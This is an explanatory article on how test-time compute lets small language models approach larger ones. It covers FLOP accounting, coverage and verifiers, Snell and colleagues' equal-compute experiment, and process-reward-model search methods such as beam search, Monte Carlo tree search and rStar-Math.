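# Test-time compute as a way for small models to match much larger ones

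## Test-time compute, training compute and what it means to match a larger model

Test-time compute is the computation that a trained language model uses to answer one question or do one task. Training compute is the far larger amount that the developer uses once to make the model. For years developers got better answers mainly by increasing training compute, building bigger models and training them on more text. But anyone with a copy of a trained model can also increase test-time compute. They can have the model reason at length before it answers, ask it the same question a hundred times and keep one of the answers, or run a program that checks each attempt. On some tasks this lets a small model score as well as one many times its size.

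Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, while many small models are free to download and run on ordinary hardware. To the extent that inference (running a finished model) can replace training, people with a modest budget gain abilities that used to require a large one. Several laws also classify AI models by training compute, which works only if training compute tracks what a model can do.

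### The cost of training and the cost of answering

A language model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text to predict what comes next. Training sets the parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, so an "8B" model has eight billion. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. A model writes one token at a time and runs through its parameters again for each. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the final answer, so they can produce far more tokens than the user sees, and each hidden token takes as much computation as a visible one.

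The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb turn model sizes into FLOP, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs more. The computer makes the same forward pass and then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP for every training token. For a model that reads D tokens in training:

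- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- compute for one answer ≈ 2 × N × tokens in the answer

(Reading the question also costs about 2N per token, but questions are usually short.)

For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the training rule closely matches the published figure. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number of active parameters, as in the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026). *UberWeb* estimates that Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a twentieth of the compute used for the Llama model.

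The rule for answers is rougher because it leaves out the computation needed to relate each new token to all the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because they worked with texts of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, in a standard model with an internal width of 4,096 numbers, the omitted computation adds about 2% at that length. At around 49,000 tokens it equals all the other computation combined, and some reasoning models generate more tokens than that on a single hard problem. FLOP counts also exclude the memory that holds the earlier text, called the key-value cache.

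Training a 70B model on two trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a 7B model on the same tokens takes a tenth of that, 8.4 × 10^22. To generate a 1,000-token answer, the 70B model uses 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. The 7B model again needs a tenth as much, so ten answers from it take about as much compute as one equally long answer from the 70B model. With ten attempts per question, the 7B model therefore uses less compute overall because its training took less. With more than ten, it uses more compute per question than the 70B model, and which model uses less overall depends on how many questions it has to answer.

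Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, turn the same trade-off into a rule for choosing which model to train. They allow 140 billion FLOP per token served, enough for one pass through a 70B model, and give every smaller model as many attempts as fit: ten for a 7B, seventy for a 1B. The usual advice, which counts only training compute, is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. When the budget also includes repeated attempts, their fitted scaling law favors a much smaller model trained on much more text. They fitted the law to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters each, on fairly easy tasks, so applying it to larger models is an extrapolation. Developers already lean this way, though. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

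This weakens the ratio in the example, which assumes that both models train on the same text. A small model that trains on more text than its larger rival saves less compute than its size suggests. The 6ND rule also leaves out help from other models. Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llamas after their main training, and the small models' totals don't include that compute. A model can therefore have a low FLOP count even if it couldn't have been made without another model that took far more compute to train.

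Only experiments can show whether ten answers that each take little compute are worth one that takes a lot. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the earliest measurement of this trade-off. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks used AlphaZero, a method that picks each move by searching a tree of possible continuations, so Jones could change the amount of search during play without changing the training. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until there was no search left to remove. So a network with a tenth of the training compute can play as well if it searches about 15 times as much.

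Jones had thought test-time compute was much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one substituted so easily for the other. He came to believe this was because a search only has to do well in the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position. The two factors are similar in size but multiply very different amounts, since the developer trains the network once and runs the search at every move. Hex is also a favorable case because its rules are exact and the winner is always clear.

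### Ways of spending compute on an answer

The simplest way for a language model to use more test-time compute is a longer chain of thought. The model writes more reasoning before answering, or criticizes its draft and revises it. All the computation goes into a single attempt, so if the model misreads the problem at the start, it has to detect the mistake itself. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from methods that produce several complete attempts and from methods that judge unfinished attempts.

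A model can make independent attempts at the same question because its output is partly random and varies from one attempt to the next. Majority voting then selects the most frequent answer, while best-of-N selects the one that a scorer rates highest.

Search over partial solutions uses a scorer, often a process reward model trained to grade single steps, to rate solutions before they are finished. The system extends the promising ones and drops the rest, which saves the compute of finishing attempts that went wrong early. But if the system drops every path to the right answer, further computation on the remaining paths can't recover it.

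In aggregation, the model reads several of its attempts and writes a new answer. Unlike voting, this can combine a good opening from one attempt with a good ending from another. It can also run in rounds, with the new answers from one round used as input to the next. As *ODSA* (2026) points out, the compute required rises with both the number of attempts and the number of rounds, and a fixed schedule uses as much on an easy problem as on a hard one. Working systems often mix these methods.

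### Attempts, coverage and verifiers

Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success.

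Putting a model's average score into that formula gives too high a result. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of solving each problem in half of a test and never solves the rest. Its average is again 0.1, but ten attempts give a coverage of only 45%, and coverage can't exceed 50% however many attempts it makes. A small model's gain from repeated attempts therefore depends less on its average score than on how many problems it solves at least occasionally.

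Turning coverage into accuracy also requires a verifier that can tell which attempt is right, such as a proof checker, a set of tests, or another model that grades answers. Without a good one, much of the coverage is wasted. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers from each of 20 model setups on 120 competition mathematics problems. The most accurate setup, a 30B Qwen model, got 75.6% with a single answer. Its coverage at 80 attempts was 91.7%, but voting over the 80 answers reached just 78.3%. Choosing the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average lowered accuracy to 65.8%.

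Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of benchmark, which differ in what the model can check its answers against while it works. Competition mathematics problems, such as those in the American AIME contest, have short final answers. The grader has the answer key, but the model has nothing to check against unless the task is to write a formal proof for a proof checker such as Lean. Programming tasks come with tests, and a system can often run at least some of them before it submits. Questions of fact and specialist knowledge have no comparable check. The best-known benchmark of this kind is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that test both knowledge and reasoning.

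### Four meanings of "match"

A claim that a small model "matches" a large one may mean that it gets the same score on one benchmark, the same score for equal total FLOP, or the same score for equal money, or that it has the same range of abilities. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another.

Equal scores on a single benchmark are the easiest kind of match to show. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3B model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo that averages 94.3 on the 2026 AIME with one attempt per problem. The paper lists DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, at 94.2 and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, at 93.3. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a one-point gap means very little, but the 3B model clearly scores in the same range. Its score rises to 97.1 when it makes 32 attempts per problem and checks the key claims in each.

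Comparing models at equal FLOP is stricter, because all of the small model's attempts count toward its total. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 at the same inference FLOP. The 8B model always had higher coverage on two sets of mathematics word problems and one of formal proofs, but the 70B model nearly always did better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The word-problem results are coverage figures, so a user without the answer key would have got fewer correct answers. The comparison also leaves out training compute, and including it would favor the small model further.

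The price a user pays does not follow FLOP closely. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five low-priced models up to four times the token allowance of a single answer, counted the dollar cost of every call, and compared the models with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. The table shows the highest-scoring low-priced setup in each field, or the cheapest of these if several tied. This was a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in every field.

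| Task | Flash setup | Flash score | Flash cost per task | Opus 5.5 score | Opus 5.5 cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | three attempts, the model picks one | 52 of 60 | $0.176 | 57 of 60 | $0.103 |
| Programming | one attempt | 99 of 100 | $0.013 | 93 of 100 | $0.028 |
| Workflows in apps | two plans, the model carries out one | 82 of 160 | $0.020 | 148 of 160 | $0.097 |
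| Command-line tasks | one attempt | 3 of 30 | $0.307 | 13 of 30 | $1.930 |

In mathematics, extra attempts raised the number of problems Flash solved from 46 to 52, but it still solved fewer than Opus and cost more. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half the standard rate, the same setup would have cost less than Opus, but it would have been no more accurate. In programming, Flash matched Opus with a single attempt, so the match didn't come from extra inference. Both reach 99 once Opus has a software library that the test environment lacked. A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per answer. GLM-5 costs $3.20 per million output tokens and Opus costs $20, yet a single answer to a mathematics problem cost $0.175 from GLM-5 and $0.103 from Opus.

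An older comparison had the opposite result. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts with the cheap DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. But they used the software's own tests to determine which attempts counted as solved. Prices have also changed many times since, and a match in price applies only to a particular pair of models in a particular month.

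Matching the larger model's full range of abilities is the hardest standard, and it matters most to anyone who wants to replace that model altogether. VibeThinker-3B falls short of it. On GPQA Diamond it scores 70.2 against 87.6 for Kimi K2.5, and the 32-attempt procedure that helped so much in mathematics raises its score only to 72.9. Xu and colleagues don't claim to have matched the leading general models. They suggest that reasoning about checkable problems can be compressed into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs more of them. The workflow and command-line rows of the table show a similar gap in tasks where the model has to act. Small models may also be weaker at judgment. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well models judge machine-learning research proposals, every model did better with more test-time compute, but Claude Opus 5 at its lowest setting equaled or beat most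 of the others at their best.

Many of these comparisons also deliberately give the small model many attempts and the large model only one. Brown and colleagues, for instance, found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 56% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts, while the record for systems that tried once was 43%. This fairly tests whether the owner of a small model can get the results that a user of the large one normally gets. It doesn't show that the small model has caught up, because the large model can be given more attempts too. Within a model family, Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rises along similarly shaped curves, with stronger models needing fewer attempts to reach the same coverage. Given the same number of extra attempts, the larger model should therefore keep its lead until both run out of problems they can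 solve.

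## A small model against one 14 times larger at equal total compute

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between training and search, which Jones had measured in a board game, in a language model that solves mathematics problems. Their paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, came from UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind and first appeared in August 2024. They examined what happens if a developer trains a small model instead of one with about 14 times as many parameters and uses all the compute saved for inference.

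The small model was PaLM 2-S\*, a Google language model. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition questions, with 12,000 for training and 500 for testing. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is reasoning from it. That choice favors inference, but the test is stricter than many comparisons of this kind because the system had to pick its final answer without seeing the answer key, so the scores measure accuracy rather than coverage.

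### Searching and revising

Snell and colleagues tried two ways of using the extra compute, one of which was search. The small model wrote solutions step by step, and scores from a process reward model, trained to estimate from each step how likely the solution was to end correctly, determined which ones to keep. In the simplest version, the small model finished N solutions, and the system added up the scores of those that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This combines best-of-N with majority voting. Beam search instead used the scores to prune unfinished solutions.

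The other way was revision, where the model reads its earlier attempts and writes a better one. Language models of the time were poor at correcting their own reasoning when simply told to, so Snell and colleagues trained one to do it. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. For the last wrong answer, they chose the one closest to the correct answer, character by character, so that the model would learn to repair a mistake and not just start over. They then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S\* to write the correct answer after reading the wrong ones. The model could keep revising well beyond four rounds, reading only its latest four attempts each time, and its accuracy kept rising gradually.

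But every earlier attempt in the training sequences was wrong, so the model had no practice in keeping a correct answer. It turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. The system therefore uses a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the answers in the chain, rather than always returning the last one. The process reward model judged revised answers poorly, so Snell and colleagues trained a second verifier. With either method, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. After Snell and colleagues trained the revision model further on its own successful chains, long chains of revisions made its answers much less accurate.

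### Choosing a method by difficulty

The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues had PaLM 2-S\* answer every test question 2,048 times, then sorted the questions by the share of correct answers into five levels of about 100 each. These levels predicted the benefit of extra compute better than MATH's human-assigned difficulty labels.

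On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. It found solutions that scored well for the wrong reasons, some padded with repetitive steps and others only a step or two long. On the third and fourth levels, where the model rarely reached a right answer on its own, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest level, no search method made meaningful progress.

A model can revise its answers in one long chain or in several shorter chains that each start afresh. A single long chain worked best on easy questions, since the first attempt usually needed only small corrections. On harder questions, the best results came from mixing revisions with fresh starts, which let the model try a different approach.

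Snell and colleagues' "compute-optimal" policy uses whichever setting gave the highest accuracy for each difficulty level and budget. They chose the settings on half of the questions in each level, measured accuracy on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so that no question was used to choose its own setting. With revisions, 64 attempts under this policy beat 256 under best-of-N. With search, 16 attempts came close to best-of-N with 64. The policy therefore reduced the number of attempts needed by up to a factor of four.

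The saving doesn't account for the compute used to estimate how hard each question is. Sampling 2,048 answers per question takes about eight times as much compute as the largest budget in the comparison with the bigger model. Sorting the questions by difficulty also required the answer key. Snell and colleagues repeated the sorting with the verifier's average score in place of the key, which still required the 2,048 samples. They saw similar trends, though with search some of the benefit disappeared at larger budgets. They suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly from the question, which would take far less compute, but they didn't test it.

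### How many attempts equal compute allows

Suppose the small model has N parameters and trains on T tokens, and that answering every question once over its lifetime would take I tokens. Training takes 6NT FLOPs by the usual rule of thumb. Snell and colleagues count 4NI for inference, twice the usual 2NI, because a verifier of the same size also has to process every token the model generates.

A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text, costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. The small model can match that total if it multiplies its own inference by some factor k:

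- 6NT + k × 4NI = M × (6NT + 4NI)

Dividing by 4NI and solving for k gives:

- k = M + 1.5 × (T / I) × (M − 1)

The first term reflects that each answer takes less compute. The second term is the training compute the developer saved, divided by the number of questions the model will ever answer.

For M = 14, the second term is 19.5 divided by the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens. Snell and colleagues made the comparison at three values of that ratio:

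- at 0.08, k = 14 + 243.75, or about 258
- at 0.40, k = 14 + 48.75, or about 63
- at 11, k = 14 + 1.8, or about 16

The small model saves a fixed amount of compute in training, so the more questions it answers, the fewer attempts it can make at each one. For a model that trains on 10 trillion tokens and writes answers of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 0.08 means 800 million answers over its lifetime, and a ratio of 11 means 110 billion. If the model answered only a million questions, it could make about 195,000 attempts at each one. With unlimited use, the allowance falls towards 14 attempts, which comes only from the small model using less compute per answer.

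### Where the small model won and lost

The table compares the small model with revisions to the larger model answering once. The percentages are relative, so if the larger model solved 40% of a group of questions, a gain of 21.6% would put the small model at 48.6%.

| Questions | Ratio 0.08 (258 times the inference) | Ratio 0.40 (63 times) | Ratio 11 (16 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +21.6% | +16.7% | +5.4% |
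| Medium | +27.8% | +3.5% | −24.3% |
| Hard | +11.8% | −11.9% | −37.2% |

With revision, the small model beat the larger one on all three difficulty groups under light use. Under heavy use, it kept a small lead on easy questions and lost clearly on the others. It did worse with search, winning three of nine comparisons, tying one and losing five. Its best search result was a gain of 19.1% on easy questions under light use, and its worst was a loss of 52.9% on hard questions under heavy use.

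The 11.8% gain on hard questions is relative, so it can look large even if both models solve few of them. The hard group also includes more than the hardest of the five difficulty levels. On that level, Snell and colleagues found that extra inference helped very little and that more training was the better use of compute. The coverage formula shows why. If a model solves a question once in 2,048 attempts, it has about a 12% chance of producing even one correct answer in 258 attempts, and the verifier would still have to pick that answer out from 257 wrong ones.

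"Easy" and "hard" here are relative to this particular model, and more of the questions would be easy for a stronger small model. So the result doesn't set a fixed limit on what inference can do. But the small model must already solve a question reasonably often before extra inference can make it more reliable.

The ratios also help show whom the experiment applies to. A developer choosing which model to train saves a lot of training compute by choosing the small one, and can use that compute for attempts. Someone who downloads finished models for free saves no training compute, so their allowance is 14. That is close to the heavy-use column, where the small model wins only on easy questions.

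### Charging for the verifier

The formula counts a verifier on both sides. The larger model answers once and has no other answers to choose from, so it doesn't need one. Its inference should cost 2MNI, half of what the formula charges. With that change the two sides are:

- 6NT + k × 4NI = M × (6NT + 2NI)

and the allowance becomes:

- k = M/2 + 1.5 × (T / I) × (M − 1)

The small model loses seven attempts per question at every level of use. The next table compares this with the published allowance and with a third case, in which the small model also has no verifier and chooses its answer by majority vote. In that case, the compute per token is 2N for every answer, and the factor rises from 1.5 to 3.

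| Ratio of inference to training tokens | Published formula | Verifier charged to the small model only | No verifier for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 258 | 251 | 502 |
| 0.40 | 63 | 56 | 112 |
| 11 | 16 | 9 | 18 |

The correction hardly matters with light use, because nearly all of the allowance comes from the saving in training. With heavy use, it removes almost half of the attempts. The small model's only remaining lead in that case, 5.4% on easy questions, came from a 16-fold budget and would have to hold up with a 9-fold one. Someone who downloads both models would likewise get 7 verified attempts instead of 14.

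Going without a verifier allows about twice as many attempts for the same compute, but each attempt helps less. Snell and colleagues found that the base model generally did worse than the larger model when it used only a majority vote to choose its answer.

In the August 2024 version, Snell and colleagues instead counted inference compute as the usual 2NI and gave the three ratios as 0.16, 0.79 and 22. With that version's formula, these ratios give the same allowances of about 258, 63 and 16. The published version therefore kept the budgets but roughly halved the amount of use each one represents, so the meaning of a ratio from this experiment depends on which version it comes from.

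### What the larger model did not get

The larger model answered each question once, taking the most probable token at every step, without revisions, search or voting. This matters most with light use, where the small model did best, because extra attempts would have added little to the larger model's total compute. At a ratio of 0.08, training makes up about 97% of that total, so letting the larger model answer four times and take a vote would have raised it by about 8%. The experiment compares putting all the extra compute into either size or inference, and a mixture of the two could well beat both.

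Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model to revise its answers, using the MATH training questions, while the larger model was an ordinary base model. They leave the fine-tuning compute out of the total because it is tiny compared with the compute used for the original training. That is reasonable accounting, but fine-tuning can raise accuracy a lot with very little compute.

One check suggests that some of the small model's advantage over the larger one came from fine-tuning on the right kind of problem. To see whether the result depended on a good verifier, the researchers repeated the comparison with worse ones. Even when they reversed 20% of a process reward model's verdicts at random, it was good enough for the small model to beat the larger one on easy and medium questions with light use. They also replaced the verifier with majority voting over independent answers, first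 from the base model and then from the revision model. The base model generally lost to the larger model, while the revision model could beat it on easy and medium questions. Both sampled in parallel and used voting, so the difference between them comes from the fine-tuning. A fairer test would have given the larger model the same training.

Since then, developers have built something like revision into the models themselves. Snell and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which learned to write long chains of thought, as similar in spirit to the revision model. Large models now routinely reason at length, so a large model that answers without extra inference is no longer the natural comparison.

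### Equal-compute comparisons since 2025

Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* and Liu and colleagues' *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) soon repeated the main finding with models that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues report that a 1B model with search can outscore a 405B model on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH questions.

Snell and colleagues trained both sizes of model on the same amount of text. They left open what happens if the developer uses the saved compute to train the small model for longer. Roberts and colleagues at Wisconsin and Stanford answered part of this in the experiments with tiny models that produced the scaling law for overtraining. They fixed training compute at 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and inference at 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token for every model. Within those budgets, a 37-million-parameter model can train on about 115 billion tokens and make about 27 attempts, while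 a 901-million-parameter model can train on fewer than 5 billion tokens and make one attempt.

The overtrained small models outperformed the larger ones on all eight tasks. On a set of simple reasoning questions, the 37M model reached 57.9% coverage, against 18.4% for the 901M model that was best under the usual training-only rule. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the missing last word of a passage, coverage was 49.9% for a 37M model and 27.3% for a 455M model. On some tasks, both models scored close to zero. Coverage on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 1.2% against 0.22%, and rose only after fine-tuning on the task, to 56.1% for the best overtrained model and 29.0% for the larger model. These coverage figures all assume a perfect verifier.

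*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares more recent models by computing time instead of FLOP. It gives extra inference to Qwen3-VL-4B, an Alibaba model that reads images as well as text, but not to the 32B model of the same family, and compares their accuracy for a given computing time on three benchmarks. This comparison does not include training compute. Across the models in the study, those with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained the most from extra inference, often coming close to larger models and sometimes beating them. On benchmarks that test only perception, extra inference lowered accuracy, which fits the idea that it mainly helps with reasoning.

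*Scale or Reason?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares small models trained to write out their reasoning, using a larger model's outputs, with models that had ordinary instruction training and answer more directly. At equal size, the reasoning models did better. But reasoning takes many more tokens, and at equal compute the models with ordinary training did better on most of the tests. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B model with ordinary training matched a 3B reasoning model using a fifth of the training compute. Even on open-ended mathematics, where reasoning should help most, a 7B model with ordinary training matched a 1.5B reasoning model that took 1.6 times as much compute to train.

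The two 2025 results don't directly contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues let a small model search with the help of a process reward model, while *Scale or Reason?* tests whether teaching a small model to reason at length is worthwhile. But *Scale or Reason?* shows that a small model can lose its advantage when the comparison includes the compute for its special training, which Snell and colleagues left out. FLOP counts may also favor small models because they ignore the movement of data in and out of memory. *Kinetics*, an analysis of models from 0.6B to 32B, finds that this omission makes such comparisons greatly overestimate small models.

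## Step-by-step search in small mathematics models

In 2025, two groups used search over partial solutions to help models with 1 to 7 billion parameters match the mathematics scores of much larger ones. The results depend heavily on the scorer, usually a process reward model (PRM).

### Training a model to score steps

To train a PRM, a developer needs many scored solution steps. Human experts can supply the scores, but that is slow and expensive. A cheaper method needs only problems with known answers. A language model randomly generates several completions of the same partial solution, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the score of the latest step.

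Take the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8, whose solution is x = 7. Suppose a small model finishes the solution eight times from each of three possible first steps:

| First step | Correct? | Completions that reach 7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3x − 6 = x + 8 | yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| B: x − 2 = (x + 8)/3 | yes | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| C: 3x − 2 = x + 8 | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |

A and B are equally correct, but B leaves a fraction, and this model often makes mistakes with fractions. C is wrong, yet one completion reached 7 because a later mistake cancelled the first. The score therefore estimates how often one particular model succeeds from a given step, not whether the step is correct, and with only eight completions the estimate is rough.

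The developer then trains a language model to predict these scores from the problem and the steps so far, usually after replacing the part of the network that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The finished PRM can score steps on new problems without being given the answer.

### Beam search on one equation

Beam search develops a fixed number of partial solutions in parallel. In Hugging Face's open reproduction of the work by Snell and colleagues, the model writes N first steps and the system keeps the N/M with the highest PRM scores. The model then writes M continuations of each, which brings the number back to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

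Here is the same equation with N = 4, M = 2 and invented scores:

| Round | Steps and PRM scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 3x − 6 = x + 8 (0.80); B: x − 2 = (x + 8)/3 (0.55); C: 3x − 2 = x + 8 (0.30); D: 3x + 6 = x + 8 (0.10) | A and B |
| 2 | from A: 2x − 6 = 8 (0.85), 4x − 6 = 8 (0.25); from B: 3x − 6 = x + 8 (0.70), x − 2 = x + 8/3 (0.05) | 2x − 6 = 8 and 3x − 6 = x + 8 |
| 3 | from A: 2x = 14 (0.95), 2x = 2 (0.15); from B: 2x − 6 = 8 (0.85), 2x = 2 (0.10) | 2x = 14 and 2x − 6 = 8 |

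One more step gives x = 7. The model writes about as much text as it would for four independent solutions, but hardly any of it builds on the mistakes in C and D.

Now suppose the PRM wrongly gives C a score of 0.90. The system keeps C and A and drops B. The next steps from C, such as 2x − 2 = 8 and 3x = x + 10, follow correctly from it, so the PRM might score them at 0.92 and 0.91. Both score higher than A's best continuation, at 0.85, so the system drops A too, and the search ends at x = 5. Hugging Face found that one highly scored step could dominate its own search trees in this way. Its remedy, diverse verifier tree search, divides the budget among subtrees and searches each one independently. This worked better than ordinary beam search at large budgets but worse at small ones.

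### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a step that looked poor at first. It builds a tree of possible steps over many passes, called rollouts. In each rollout, the system follows the most promising steps from the problem to the edge of the tree, has the model write new steps there, and continues to a final answer. It then adds +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one to each step's total along the path.

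To choose between steps, the system calculates a value for each:

- value = total / visits + c × √(ln(visits to the parent step) / visits)

The first term is the step's average result so far. The second is a bonus that is larger for steps with few visits, and the constant c sets its weight. With c = 2, the three first steps might look like this after six rollouts:

| First step | Visits | Total | Average | Bonus | Value |
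|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1 | 0.33 | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1.00 | 2.68 | 1.68 |

The next rollout goes to B, although A has the better average. If that rollout ends in a wrong answer, B's value falls to 1.28, while A's rises to 1.94 because the parent now has more visits, and the search returns to A. C's value has risen to 1.79, so it may still get another try. One misleading result therefore does less damage than in beam search, but the search takes many more steps.

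This version needs the answer key, so it can only produce training data. It produces correct solutions for teaching the small model and step averages for teaching the PRM. On a new problem, PRM scores must replace the +1 and −1. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey, describes mathematics as an ideal setting for the method because its clear, checkable answers make results easy to score.

### A 1B model against a 405B model

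Hugging Face ran beam search with Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500. Beam search with 4 samples was as accurate as best-of-N with 16, and with 16 samples it was as accurate as best-of-N with 256. With 32 samples, the 1B model matched Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy of nearly 55%. A 3B model, using the best method for each difficulty level, was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B. But the process reward model that guided the 1B model had 8 billion parameters, as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

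Liu and colleagues tested more combinations, using language models from 0.5B to 72B, seven PRMs and three methods (best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search). Most experiments allowed up to 256 samples per problem. The larger models they compared against answered each problem once, with a chain of thought. "Search" in the table means whichever of the three methods suited the model, the PRM and the problem's difficulty.

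| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | one answer | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | search | 66.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | search, 512 samples | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | search | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | one answer | 94.8 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one answer | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | one answer | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | search | 95.2 | 83.3 |

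The 1B model beat the 405B model by four problems out of 500, using 512 samples. On the harder AIME problems, the 1B model solved 3 of 30 and the 405B model solved 7. The 3B result is more convincing because that model beat the 405B model on both tests.

With search, the 7B model solved 25 AIME problems, six more than without it and about one more than o1 or DeepSeek-R1, though R1 scored higher on MATH-500. But most of the 7B model's ability came from R1, which has 671 billion parameters and generated the 800,000 solutions used to train the smaller model.

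The seven PRMs had these sizes:

- Math-Shepherd: 7B
- RLHFlow, in two versions: 8B each
- Skywork: 1.5B and 7B
- Qwen2.5-Math: 7B and 72B

Liu and colleagues don't say which PRM produced each headline score. Their summary gives 91.0 on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model without long reasoning. It reached that score with the 72B PRM and scored 88.0 with the 7B PRM. Some of the other headline scores may therefore also come from a PRM far larger than the model it guided.

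The size of the PRM greatly affects how much compute the search takes. By the usual rule of thumb, generating 512 solutions with a 1B model takes about 1.3 times as much compute as generating one equally long answer with a 405B model. If a 7B PRM also reads every token, the ratio rises to about 10, and with a 72B PRM it is about 92. The small model still takes far less compute to train. Liu and colleagues put training compute at 1.62 × 10^23 FLOP for the 3B model and 3.65 × 10^25 for the 405B model. But the 3B figure leaves out the PRM, and the 72B PRM was built from a 72B language model that also had to be trained.

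Larger models gained less from search. On MATH-500, search raised Qwen2.5-7B from 76.8 to 91.0 and Qwen2.5-72B from 83.8 to 91.8, narrowing the gap between them from 7.0 points to 0.8.

### How Microsoft built rStar-Math

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research Asia trained a small model and its PRM together, using tree search to produce the data for both. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 747,000 problems with known answers, including some problems written by GPT-4.

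In each round, a model searched for solutions to every problem in the collection. It wrote each step in both words and Python code, and the system threw out steps whose code failed to run. For each problem, the system kept the two correct solutions with the highest average step scores. The team then fine-tuned the original 7B model on these solutions, trained a new PRM, and used the improved models to search again.

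| Round | Model that searched | Problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | New 7B model alone, AIME 2024 | With search, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (236B) | 60% | 21% | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7B from round 1 | 67% | 56% | 10.0 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 7B from round 2, with PRM | 78% | 62% | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 7B from round 3, with PRM | 90% | 81% | 26.7 | 50.0 |

The largest jump came in round 2, which produced the first reliable PRM. The 7B model alone solved two more AIME problems than in round 1, and the full system solved ten more. In round 1, the team ran only eight rollouts per problem because the 236B model required so much compute, and this left the step averages too noisy to train a good PRM. They ran 16 rollouts per problem from round 2 on, and up to 128 in round 4 on problems that remained unsolved.

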